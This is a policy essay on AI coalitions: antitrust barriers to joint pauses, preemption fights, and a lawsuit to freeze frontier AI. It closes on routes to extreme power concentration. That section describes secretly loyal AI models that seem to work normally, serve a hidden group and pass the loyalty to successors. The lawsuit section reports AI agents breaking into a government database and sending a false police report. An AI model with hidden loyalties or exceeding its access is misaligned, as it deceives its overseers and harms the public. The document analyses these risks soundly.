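In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". It urged Washington to support an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the signers included Amodei and senior scientists at OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. As the payoff table shows, a company that slows down alone loses ground. The obvious solution is for the companies to agree to slow down together, but such an agreement may be illegal.

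Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds outright ("per se"), without considering the companies' reasons. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause is an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

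The risk depends on how companies design the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the others stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. A more binding scheme would work better but would also look more like an illegal agreement. Companies need to define what starts the pause, check that everyone has stopped and punish cheating, and each step would help a plaintiff prove that they had restricted output together.

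Safety might still not be an acceptable defence under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI because the danger falls mostly on people who aren't customers. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

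Sharing information is less risky, but companies are cautious about that too. Just Security reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, says antitrust concerns have kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made the law less clear in late 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

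On 18 September 2026, four consumers brought an antitrust class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a narrow antitrust waiver. OpenAI's Sam Altman answered that his company would not wait for one, and its policy chief then said it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies made an illegal agreement in public, whatever the motive, and do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They still have to prove that the companies agreed on a slowdown, because companies can work together without agreeing on one.

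Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, had already proposed an exemption in July. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information about serious AI security risks and agree to delay or limit a model's development or release. These risks include help with weapons of mass destruction, attacks on infrastructure, loss of human oversight, and theft or distillation by hostile states. Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and almost solely to reduce such a risk.

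| Type of cooperation | Current antitrust law | Under the Schiff–Banks bill |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone to pause | Little risk, because there is no agreement | No change |
| Companies share information about a dangerous capability | Often lawful, but uncertain | Protected if security is the only purpose |
| Companies let a common auditor trigger pauses | Easier to defend than a direct agreement, but uncertain | Protected on the same condition, with advance notice to the Justice Department |
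| Companies agree with one another to pause | Possibly illegal whatever the reason | Protected if reducing security risks is the only purpose, with advance notice to the Justice Department |
| A law orders all of them to pause | Largely no antitrust problem | No change |

Just Security argues that these conditions make abuse very unlikely. The article's writers had developed an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which gave the bill's sponsors input. They point to a 2015 law that protected companies sharing information about cyberattacks. Regulators had promised a year earlier not to object to such sharing, but such a promise cannot stop a private lawsuit like *Buist*.

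The bill still gives anti-monopoly advocates reason to worry. Companies planning a pause would have to notify the Justice Department but would not need its approval, and the public could not see the notice. If the companies proved their purpose, the department could stop the pause only by showing that it would probably increase the security risks, not by showing that it would damage competition. The bill also says explicitly that the right to share information does not permit price-fixing or boycotts, but it lists no such exclusions for agreements to delay. A company that fixed prices during a pause would probably fail the test of purpose, though a clear prohibition would be safer.

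Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse", but also propose a way to structure safety talks. The Trump administration dismissed the request in October as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson had doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both regulation and an antitrust shield (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). But a company can consistently want both, because if it fears a race, it might prefer a law that slows everyone and want permission to make an agreement until Congress passes such a law.

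Most of the antitrust experts who answered questions for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from regulators. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. States might offer another route. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (2026) that a state can authorise safety coordination without violating federal law. Courts generally allow a state to replace competition with regulation if it adopts a clear policy and actively supervises the companies. This would put a public official in charge of the pause, unlike a private agreement or the Schiff–Banks bill.

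Senators also tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Congress does not appear to have enacted any exemption by early December 2026. A law that ordered developers to stop at specified danger levels would suit both sides better, since companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring. Felstead calls such a law the cleanest solution and the least likely to pass soon.

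### One project instead of many

Some AI safety advocates would end the race by letting only one project build the most advanced AI. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Claire Dennis and Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. Other people have proposed a national project modeled on the Manhattan Project.

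The members of a single project would not race each other to market. They could spend longer on tests, guard one set of weights instead of several, and share safety research without worrying about antitrust law. A national project might still race against another country's, so only an international one could end the race, and only if the important countries join and obey its rules.

Hadshar and the researcher Tom Davidson argued in 2024 against merging Western developers into one project, mainly because it would give its controllers a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, with the force of governments behind it. With several developers, one may refuse to build an illegal surveillance system for a government, and an engineer who resigns in protest can work for another, but neither would be possible with a single secret project.

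Supporters of an international consortium can reply that its members would check one another. How well they did so would depend on the voting rules. If ten governments had equal votes and a simple majority decided, six could overrule the other four. If each had a veto, no small group could take control by voting, but one government could block an urgent safety measure. Neither rule would help if the staff or the host country seized the machines.

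This problem is much smaller for public compute. CalCompute would add a small public provider to a market that private companies dominate, and nobody has proposed closing private providers to make room for it.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

In 2023, AI ethics critics said that warnings of extinction flattered AI companies and drew attention away from people AI was already harming. Part of this is hard to dispute, since a company that says its product might threaten humanity is also saying that the product is very powerful. But a warning can be good advertising and still be true, whatever the company's motives.

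Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about attention more directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digital research initiative in Zurich. They found that people who saw dramatic warnings remained highly concerned about present problems. Hoes concluded that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems", the University of Zurich reported.

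This is good evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry. It is weaker evidence about how legislators divide their limited time or how foundations divide their limited money. A committee may spend its only hearing of the month on rogue AI even while people are still worried about biased hiring software.

The AI Now Institute argues that interest in existential risk strengthened governments' relationships with the technology industry, because most of the resulting safety work was voluntary and led by companies. Its example is Scale AI, which supplies data for training models and helped set testing standards at government safety institutes. The experiments do not test this argument, because voters could be as concerned about discrimination as ever while officials spent their time with the companies.

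California's recent record is more encouraging because the state acted on both agendas. In September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, Governor Newsom ordered new work on catastrophic risks and signed the law on software that disciplines or fires workers. One month in one state is too little evidence to tell what would have happened without the talk of catastrophe.

AI safety campaigners may also have practical reasons to talk more about present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. In its test of messages on 1,063 people, concern rose more when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. A campaign that used such messages would bring attention to some of the problems AI ethics advocates care about. But those advocates would have a new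 reason for suspicion if the campaign's real aim was still to prevent extinction and it dropped their issues once it had enough support.

### Why the four shared causes avoid most of these disputes

The groups can support all four causes without agreeing on how many developers there should be or how fast they should work. An engineer can report a danger at a monopoly or at one of twenty competitors. A safety framework is useful both to someone who wants to break up the company that wrote it and to someone who wants that company to slow down. Whistleblower protection and disclosure also cost companies little compared with a licence, so there is less worry about entrenchment, and neither requires competitors to talk to one another.

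Public compute is the shared cause that comes closest to the dispute about racing, because it helps more people develop AI. The groups can agree on it because it is small in scale. AI safety advocates can support 5,000 chips for university research without worrying that the university will overtake Google. A public cluster large enough to give start-ups an alternative to the big cloud companies would please anti-monopoly advocates more, but it might also add another competitor to the race.

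The groups' aims conflicted in the campaign over OpenAI, though this hardly came up. Not For Private Gain called for preserving OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer rival and assist it. An AI safety advocate would see that as a way to end a race. An anti-monopoly advocate might see two of the largest AI companies joining forces just as one of them was about to dominate. OpenAI could stop competing on its own without breaking antitrust law, but helping the rival would probably take an agreement between the two. They would then need an exemption like the one that anti-monopoly advocates distrust.

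## Did the alliances hold together?

Signing a letter takes an organisation little effort, so a list of signatures is weak evidence of an alliance. Better evidence is whether the groups kept working together after a compromise and whether they went on to demand anything new together. A few organisations did both, but many others joined for one campaign.

### Who signed in 2025

In August 2025, Nathan Calvin of Encode and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project backed two of the shared causes. They helped release the joint letter to OpenAI on 4 August and signed a letter supporting SB 53 on 7 August. A third letter that year asked a Senate committee to support S. 1792, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

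| | Letter to OpenAI | Letter for SB 53 | Letter for S. 1792 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | Helped organise | Signed as co-sponsor | Signed |
| Tech Oversight (national or California group) | Not named | Signed | Signed |
| The Signals Network | Not named | Signed | Signed |
| The Midas Project | Helped organise | Signed | No |
| Economic Security California Action | Not named | Signed as co-sponsor | No |
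| Future of Life Institute | Not named | Signed | No |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Not named | No | Signed |
| Public Citizen | Not named | No | No |
| AI Now, DAIR, Open Markets Institute | Not named | No | No |

In announcing the OpenAI letter, Encode named only some of its more than 100 signatories, so "not named" leaves open whether a group signed.

The other two lists are complete, and they show that the causes had a few organisers in common but not a common membership. Encode AI and its partners gathered 34 signatories for SB 53, largely AI safety groups and small technology companies. The Senate Judiciary Committee lists 22 for S. 1792, with many more whistleblower, labour and consumer groups. Only four organisations signed both: Encode, the Secure AI Project, the Center for Youth and AI, and The Signals Network. Tech Oversight is a fifth if its national and California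 groups count as one.

The August signatories endorsed SB 53 before Senator Wiener removed the audits and the protection for contractors. All three sponsors supported the bill until Governor Newsom signed it. The Signals Network had called the narrower definition of a whistleblower "concerning". But in Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (December 2025), it joined other whistleblower groups in praising the law's protection for employees who report catastrophic risks.

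### The OpenAI deal divided its critics

Campaigners against OpenAI's conversion reacted very differently from one another when California and Delaware agreed in October 2025 not to object to it. Not For Private Gain called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on OpenAI's first proposal, but said it was still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

Robert Weissman, by contrast, criticized the restructuring in Public Citizen's *New OpenAI Restructuring Subordinating Nonprofit to For-profit is ‘Impermissible’*. He argued that the nonprofit had not controlled the business since Sam Altman's return in 2023 and would not start now. He expected its grants, such as its planned spending on "AI resilience", to serve OpenAI's commercial interests. He also thought the nonprofit would protect OpenAI's managers from other shareholders, so that neither the public nor investors could hold them to account.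 He again asked the attorneys general to dissolve the nonprofit and give its resources, including the $130 billion stake and the value of its control, to new charities.

Members of EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition of more than 60 California groups, held views closer to Weissman's. In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained of "a bazillion conflicts of interest" and worried that other start-ups would copy OpenAI to avoid tax. Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity said he saw nothing in the announcement to show that anything meaningful had changed.

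The groups disagreed partly because they compared the deal with different things. Not For Private Gain compared the deal with the December 2024 plan, under which the nonprofit would have lost control altogether. Public Citizen compared the deal with what it believed charity law required. The deal can be much better than the December plan and still fall short of that legal standard.

The old disagreement about remedies had also returned. The critics had united behind the August 2025 letter because it only asked OpenAI questions. Once the attorneys general had settled the terms, each group had to decide whether to make the new structure work or demand that the states undo it. Not For Private Gain chose to monitor it and published five indicators of good faith. In May 2026, EyesOnOpenAI asked California to reopen the deal. Both groups were still criticising OpenAI a year later, but they do not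 appear to have made another joint demand.

### Subpoenas, donors and elections

OpenAI put its critics under legal pressure while the restructuring was still under negotiation. In Elon Musk's lawsuit against it, the company subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, including Encode, the Midas Project, the San Francisco Foundation and the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Calvin said a sheriff's deputy came to his home in August 2025 with a demand that covered his private messages about SB 53. OpenAI replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the conversion, and that the company wanted to know who was funding its critics. It was fair to ask whether Musk was funding them, but messages about a state bill had little to do with that question.

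The subpoenas were a burden for small organisations. Johnston said that insurers refused to cover the Midas Project afterwards. But the subpoenas did not divide the groups, perhaps because OpenAI had sent them to both AI safety groups and a California foundation. Encode and FLI later signed a letter with Public Citizen and the Tech Oversight Project in May 2026, and the San Francisco Foundation's coalition kept pressing Attorney General Bonta.

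Money from technology fortunes might have been more divisive, since anti-monopoly advocates campaign against the power of such fortunes. But both sides have donors of this kind, so neither could easily make the money a reason to leave. In 2021, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, who later signed the August 2025 letter to OpenAI, gave FLI a very large amount of cryptocurrency. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, is the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, which has funded much of the AI safety field. Another Facebook co-founder, Chris Hughes, helped found the Economic Security Project, an anti-monopoly group. These ties are still a fair reason to ask whether a group would criticise its donor's company.

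Anthropic was an ally on some issues and an opponent on others. It supported SB 53, and in 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in a budget bill. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes both him and Public Citizen. Amodei called the ban "far too blunt an instrument", while Public Citizen said it undermined public safety, privacy and democratic governance. Despite their shared opposition to the ban, Public Citizen sued Anthropic in November 2026.

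Election spending gave many of the groups a common opponent in Leading the Future, a political fund that backs candidates who favour light regulation of AI. In a May 2026 letter to the Massachusetts congresswoman Lori Trahan, Tech Oversight Project (2026) and its partners said the fund was spending "hundreds of millions of dollars" on the midterm elections. They said Trump's allies at OpenAI, Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were bankrolling it. The OpenAI money came from the company's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, not from the company itself.

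The signatories did not mention spending on the other side. Anthropic had given $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. One of its leaders, Brad Carson, is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). ARI did not sign the letter to Trahan but ran its own advertisements in Massachusetts with the same demand. A campaigner who objects to AI companies' money in politics has reason to object to both funds, even if one supports better laws. The anti-monopoly groups do not appear to have broken with ARI over the funding.

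Common Sense Media had supported SB 53 and was promoting a California ballot measure on children's use of AI chatbots. In January 2026 it merged the measure with a competing one from OpenAI, and the two campaigned together while other SB 53 supporters were still fighting OpenAI over its restructuring. This could have isolated Common Sense Media, but five months later it signed a letter with Public Citizen, the Tech Oversight Project and AI Now against a bill that would have overridden state AI laws.

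### The fight against federal preemption

The threat of preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides the laws of a lower one, brought together far more organisations than any of the four shared causes. In May 2025 a House committee approved a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing nearly all their laws on AI for ten years. About 140 organisations objected in *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter to Congress published by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC). DAIR and Data & Society signed it, and so did Encode and ARI.

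The signatories could agree because the clause threatened laws that each of them cared about. They objected on behalf of tenants whose rents are set by algorithms and people whom algorithms discriminate against, and they also warned about cyberattacks and biological weapons. They admitted that they would "undoubtedly disagree with each other" on other parts of the bill.

State politicians made much the same case. Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers’ Request to Oppose AI Preemption* describes a letter from 260 state lawmakers (130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent). Encode welcomed the letter too. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. The margin overstates senators' opposition to the ban, because even Ted Cruz, its main champion, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

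Republican leaders, with President Trump's support, then tried to put a ban on state AI laws into the annual defence bill (Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws*, 2025). More than 250 organisations signed another letter of protest (Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress*, 2025). Attorneys general from 36 states and territories also objected (NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*), including those of California and Delaware, who had just finished negotiating with OpenAI. Congress left the ban out of the bill.

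The campaigners' letters gave senators arguments, but the state officials probably mattered more. A Republican senator can easily dismiss Public Citizen, but would find it harder to dismiss a Republican attorney general from their own state.

In their December 2025 letter, Transparency International U.S., the National Whistleblower Center and other whistleblower groups refused to accept preemption in exchange for S. 1792, a bill they strongly supported. They argued that a right to report violations is hollow if Congress has abolished the laws that companies might violate. This was somewhat overstated, since S. 1792 also protects reports of serious dangers that break no law. But most reports about biased hiring software, for example, would depend on a law against it. The groups put a shared interest in state laws ahead of the bill they most wanted for themselves.

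#### Pressure without a new law

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened some broadband funding for states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. EPIC raised the same objection in July 2026, when the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state AI laws.

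An administration may be able to weaken state laws even if Butler is right. The campaigners' success in Congress did not help them in Colorado, which had passed a law against AI discrimination in 2024. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with one based mainly on notices. EPIC said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, because Colorado's governor had wanted changes since he signed the original.

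Supporters of preemption have a reasonable argument about consistency, since a company that sells hiring software in 50 states could face 50 definitions of discrimination. In R Street's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026), the free-market think tank and its allies asked for a temporary override while Congress writes a lasting national framework, so that companies would have a single, predictable standard. But the 2025 clause would have removed the state rules for ten years without replacing them with federal ones.

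#### A bill with something to offer

The Great American AI Act, a draft that Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte published in June 2026, was a harder test. It combined national safety rules with a three-year ban on state laws about AI development. California would have lost AB 2013, its law on training data, and Roll Call reported that Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" SB 53. AI ethics advocates and AI safety advocates therefore each had a state law to lose, but AI safety advocates also stood to gain national safety rules.

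In Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*, technology counsel J.B. Branch called the draft "a disastrous proposal". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. He also defended its reliance on outside auditors in comments to the Washington Examiner, but he too opposed preemption. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption clause made it harmful on balance.

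The Alliance then joined more than 130 organisations in asking congressional leaders to reject the whole draft. Demand Progress, which campaigns against corporate power, organised the letter, published as Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*. The signatories said the ban was the heart of the bill and "the rest is wrapping", which was much harsher than Steinhauser's statement.

They also explained why a ban limited to "development" might reach much further. Suppose a state forbids chatbots from helping users build biological weapons. The most reliable way to comply is to train the model to refuse, so a company could argue that the state is regulating development. It could say the same about a law against racial discrimination by lending software. A court might reject the argument, since a company can also filter a model's answers after training. But a state with a small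 legal budget might drop the case before a court ruled.

The table compares three of the letters against preemption.

| | Against the ten-year ban, May 2025 | To Trahan, May 2026 | Against the draft bill, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Citizen | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| American Economic Liberties Project | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Economic Security Project Action | Signed | Signed | Signed |
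| Data & Society | Signed | No | Signed |
| DAIR | Signed | No | No |
| AI Now | No | No | Signed |
| Open Markets Institute | No | No | Signed |
| Encode | Signed | Signed | No |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Signed | No | No |
| Future of Life Institute | No | Signed | No |
| Alliance for Secure AI | No | No | Signed |

AI Now and the Open Markets Institute had not signed the joint letters on whistleblowers and SB 53. In June 2026, they and an AI safety group signed a text that warned of AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons. This is the clearest case of AI ethics, anti-monopoly and AI safety organisations making a joint demand, and the demand was purely defensive.

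A group's absence from the June signatories is poor evidence that it disagreed. ARI did not sign, but it called preemption a "generational mistake" the same month. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that more than 200 state legislators, again split almost evenly between the parties, also asked Congress to strip preemption from the plan.

#### Narrower preemption could split the groups

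Trahan and Obernolte introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. The House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill would block new state duties on AI developers in only three areas: risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States could still regulate companies that use AI, protect children and apply their general laws.

In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI called the bill better than the draft but still objected to it. The ban on state rules would start at once, while the private auditors meant to oversee companies would take years to establish. The bill dropped the three-year limit and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Its sponsors had kept preemption but removed the kind of protection that whistleblower groups had refused to accept in exchange for it.

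Narrower bills threaten the alliance more than broad ones. A group that works on hiring software had an obvious reason to fight the 2025 ban, but the FRONTIER Act would probably leave most laws on hiring software in place. It would mainly restrict the kind of law that AI safety advocates had won in California and New York. AI ethics groups would then be defending another group's law, unless they feared that courts would read "developer" broadly.

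Trahan may have removed much of the problem on 19 November 2026, when she proposed "floor preemption". A federal law would set the minimum, and states could be stricter. For example, if Congress gave companies 15 days to report an incident, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, which a federal ceiling would prevent.

It would be harder to tell whether a state rule that required reports within 72 hours, but only after a death, was more protective than a federal rule that allowed 15 days but also covered break-ins. Broadband Breakfast raises the question of who would decide. Congress had passed no preemption law by the end of November, and Democrats take control of the House in January 2027.

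### Which partnerships lasted

Encode, Public Citizen, the Tech Oversight Project and the Economic Security Project worked together most persistently. They or their affiliates opposed OpenAI's plans and signed the letter to Trahan, and all but Public Citizen signed the SB 53 letter. In 2026 all four signed the Pro-Human declaration, which went well beyond the existing shared causes by calling for a ban on AI monopolies and, for now, on superintelligence. FLI also signed the declaration and the letter to Trahan. These groups can reasonably be called a coalition because they kept making new demands together.

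Other partnerships had a narrower purpose. The critics of OpenAI's restructuring cooperated closely for a few months and then returned to separate demands. The whistleblower groups stayed active from one bill to the next, but only on whistleblowing. The campaign against preemption has lasted since May 2025, though its membership changed from letter to letter. Its success was in blocking preemption, which did not require members to agree on what the states should do with the power they keep.

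### The lawsuit to freeze frontier AI

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) describes the four as a coalition of online safety and consumer groups: Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund.

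This was a much bolder demand than the two best-known plaintiffs had made before. In August the Alliance was still urging lawmakers to act, as a commentary by one of its staff shows (Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026)). Public Citizen had spent almost two years asking for OpenAI's charitable assets to go to an independent charity. Now it was asking a judge to stop the main work of OpenAI and its competitors (Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026)).

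The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which Bonta also used in the state's own case against OpenAI. The law lets a court forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a blog that examined the complaint, the plaintiffs identify five such practices:

- letting AI systems build better versions of themselves, over and over
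- trying to build AI that matches or far exceeds human abilities
- releasing powerful models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that their developers may be unable to control

They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which roughly means an unreasonable interference with rights that everybody shares.

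Private plaintiffs, unlike an attorney general, must have lost money or property because of the practice. The four nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy. But time spent preparing the lawsuit does not count, and the companies will probably dispute how much of the nonprofits' staff time went to anything else.

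The claim about hacking has the strongest evidence. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begins with the attack on Hugging Face. It adds that AI agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to Philadelphia's police. A court could respond to such incidents by ordering better containment, without stopping all development.

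The claim against developing general intelligence at all is harder to win because it depends mostly on harm that has not happened. The lawyers try to prove the danger with the companies' own words, such as Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", but a chief executive's guess is weak evidence of what will happen. The lawyers' better evidence is Anthropic's warning, in the documents it filed for its stock market listing, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies can be liable for misleading investors in such filings, so they have less freedom to exaggerate.

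A less sweeping request has already had some effect. Florida's attorney general asked a judge in September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models after that filing and would resume once it had more safeguards. The judge had not yet ruled. In the nonprofits' case, no court had ruled and no company had filed a response by 13 November, and there appears to have been no ruling by early December.

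The suit has the backing of Public Citizen, a consumer and anti-monopoly group, as well as an AI safety group. AI Now, DAIR, Data & Society, the Open Markets Institute and the American Economic Liberties Project are not plaintiffs, and none of them appears to have publicly endorsed or criticised the case. The AI safety groups Encode, FLI and ARI are not plaintiffs either, so the groups that are not suing come from all three camps.

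AI ethics groups would have particular difficulty with the plaintiffs' reasoning. After describing the companies' predictions of human extinction and runaway self-improvement, the lawyers write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." AI Now has long treated such predictions as unsubstantiated and useful to the companies that make them. It could support the hacking claims without accepting that passage, but it could not easily sign the whole complaint.

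## Would these measures prevent extreme concentration of power?

Preventing extreme concentration of power would be a much harder test than any these measures have faced so far. A whistleblower law does its ordinary job if it helps one engineer keep a salary, but to prevent extreme concentration it would have to work against people who may control a company, a police force or an army.

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs break the danger into three parts: AI helps a small group acquire power, the group uses it to disempower most other people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. So a law that fails to stop a group from acquiring power might still prevent that power from becoming permanent.

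Researchers have described three main routes to extreme concentration of power. One company could turn a technical lead into lasting economic dominance, a few insiders could use AI to seize control, or a government could use AI to escape the checks on its power.

### A company's lead becomes permanent

In most markets, rivals eventually catch up with the leader. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, explains why that might not happen with advanced AI. If growth is super-exponential, meaning the growth rate keeps rising, a small lead becomes proportionally larger even if every company follows the same path.

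If one company is a year ahead of another and each doubles its output every year, the leader always has twice the follower's output. But if each company's output doubles in its first year, quadruples in its second and grows eightfold in its third, the lead widens. The leader has 2 times the follower's output after one year (2 to 1), 4 times after two years (8 to 2) and 8 times after three (64 to 8). This happens even though the follower grows just as the leader did a year earlier.

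Hadshar calls the extreme version "outgrowing the world". If a company with 1% of world output doubled its output every year while everyone else's grew by 3%, it would have half of world output after about seven years and 99% after 14. These growth rates are invented, and the company would have to keep its monopoly on the best AI the whole time. Hadshar lists this route as speculative.

A company could gain political power well before that. Governments have an economic reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and educated people work and pay taxes. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, governments would have more reason to please those companies.

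There is good evidence of concentration today, mostly in chips and data centres. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's computing capacity for AI, and that Nvidia had 83% of the market for AI chips by value in early 2026. The OECD finds lively competition among developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products build on, but structural risks elsewhere in the supply chain. This is evidence of ordinary market power, and the claim that it would lead to permanent dominance depends on an argument about future growth.

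### Insiders seize control

Coups have usually needed soldiers, though sometimes only a few battalions that could persuade the rest to stand aside. In Forethought's 2025 work on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar asked whether a small group could use AI instead of soldiers. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that they considered secret loyalties a key risk. A secretly loyal AI advances the interests of one person or group while appearing to work normally.

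An AI company's chief executive might tell an automated research system to plant a secret loyalty in the next model. That model could then pass the loyalty on to the successors it helps build. A few generations later, the company might sell a model with this loyalty to the army, and neither the soldiers nor most of the company's engineers would have had to agree to the plan. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (Banerjee, 2026) argues that senior executives are unusually well placed to do this, because they can bypass security rules and will be among the last people whose jobs AI takes over.

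Seizing one institution could be a large step towards extreme concentration of power, but it would not be enough by itself, because no single institution makes all of a society's important decisions.

### A government escapes its checks

Heads of government depend on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, who can refuse an order or even remove the person giving it. Stead and Hobbs think AI could weaken their role by letting a leader carry out decisions directly. The simplest case is a military AI system trained to obey the head of state even if an order breaks the law. Developers could build in this loyalty openly, without needing to hide it.

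A leader might not need a coup either. In an interview, Hadshar doubted that checks and balances which evolved over centuries at human speed would work at the speed of AI. If a court takes a year to rule on a surveillance programme, the government may have replaced the programme several times by then.

Stead and Hobbs call the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon a "warning shot". Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused and declared the company a supply-chain risk, and in September a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). But a California court had ruled against the government over a parallel designation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills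 Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). The dispute is evidence that a government will punish a supplier for setting limits, but weak evidence that this government could escape the courts, because it had to defend itself in two of them.

### Reasons to doubt the three routes

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the useful point that concentrated power does not by itself make disempowerment permanent, so anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and dominant companies have powerful enemies. The people who hold power now, including voters and the press, would fight to keep it if they could tell what was happening.

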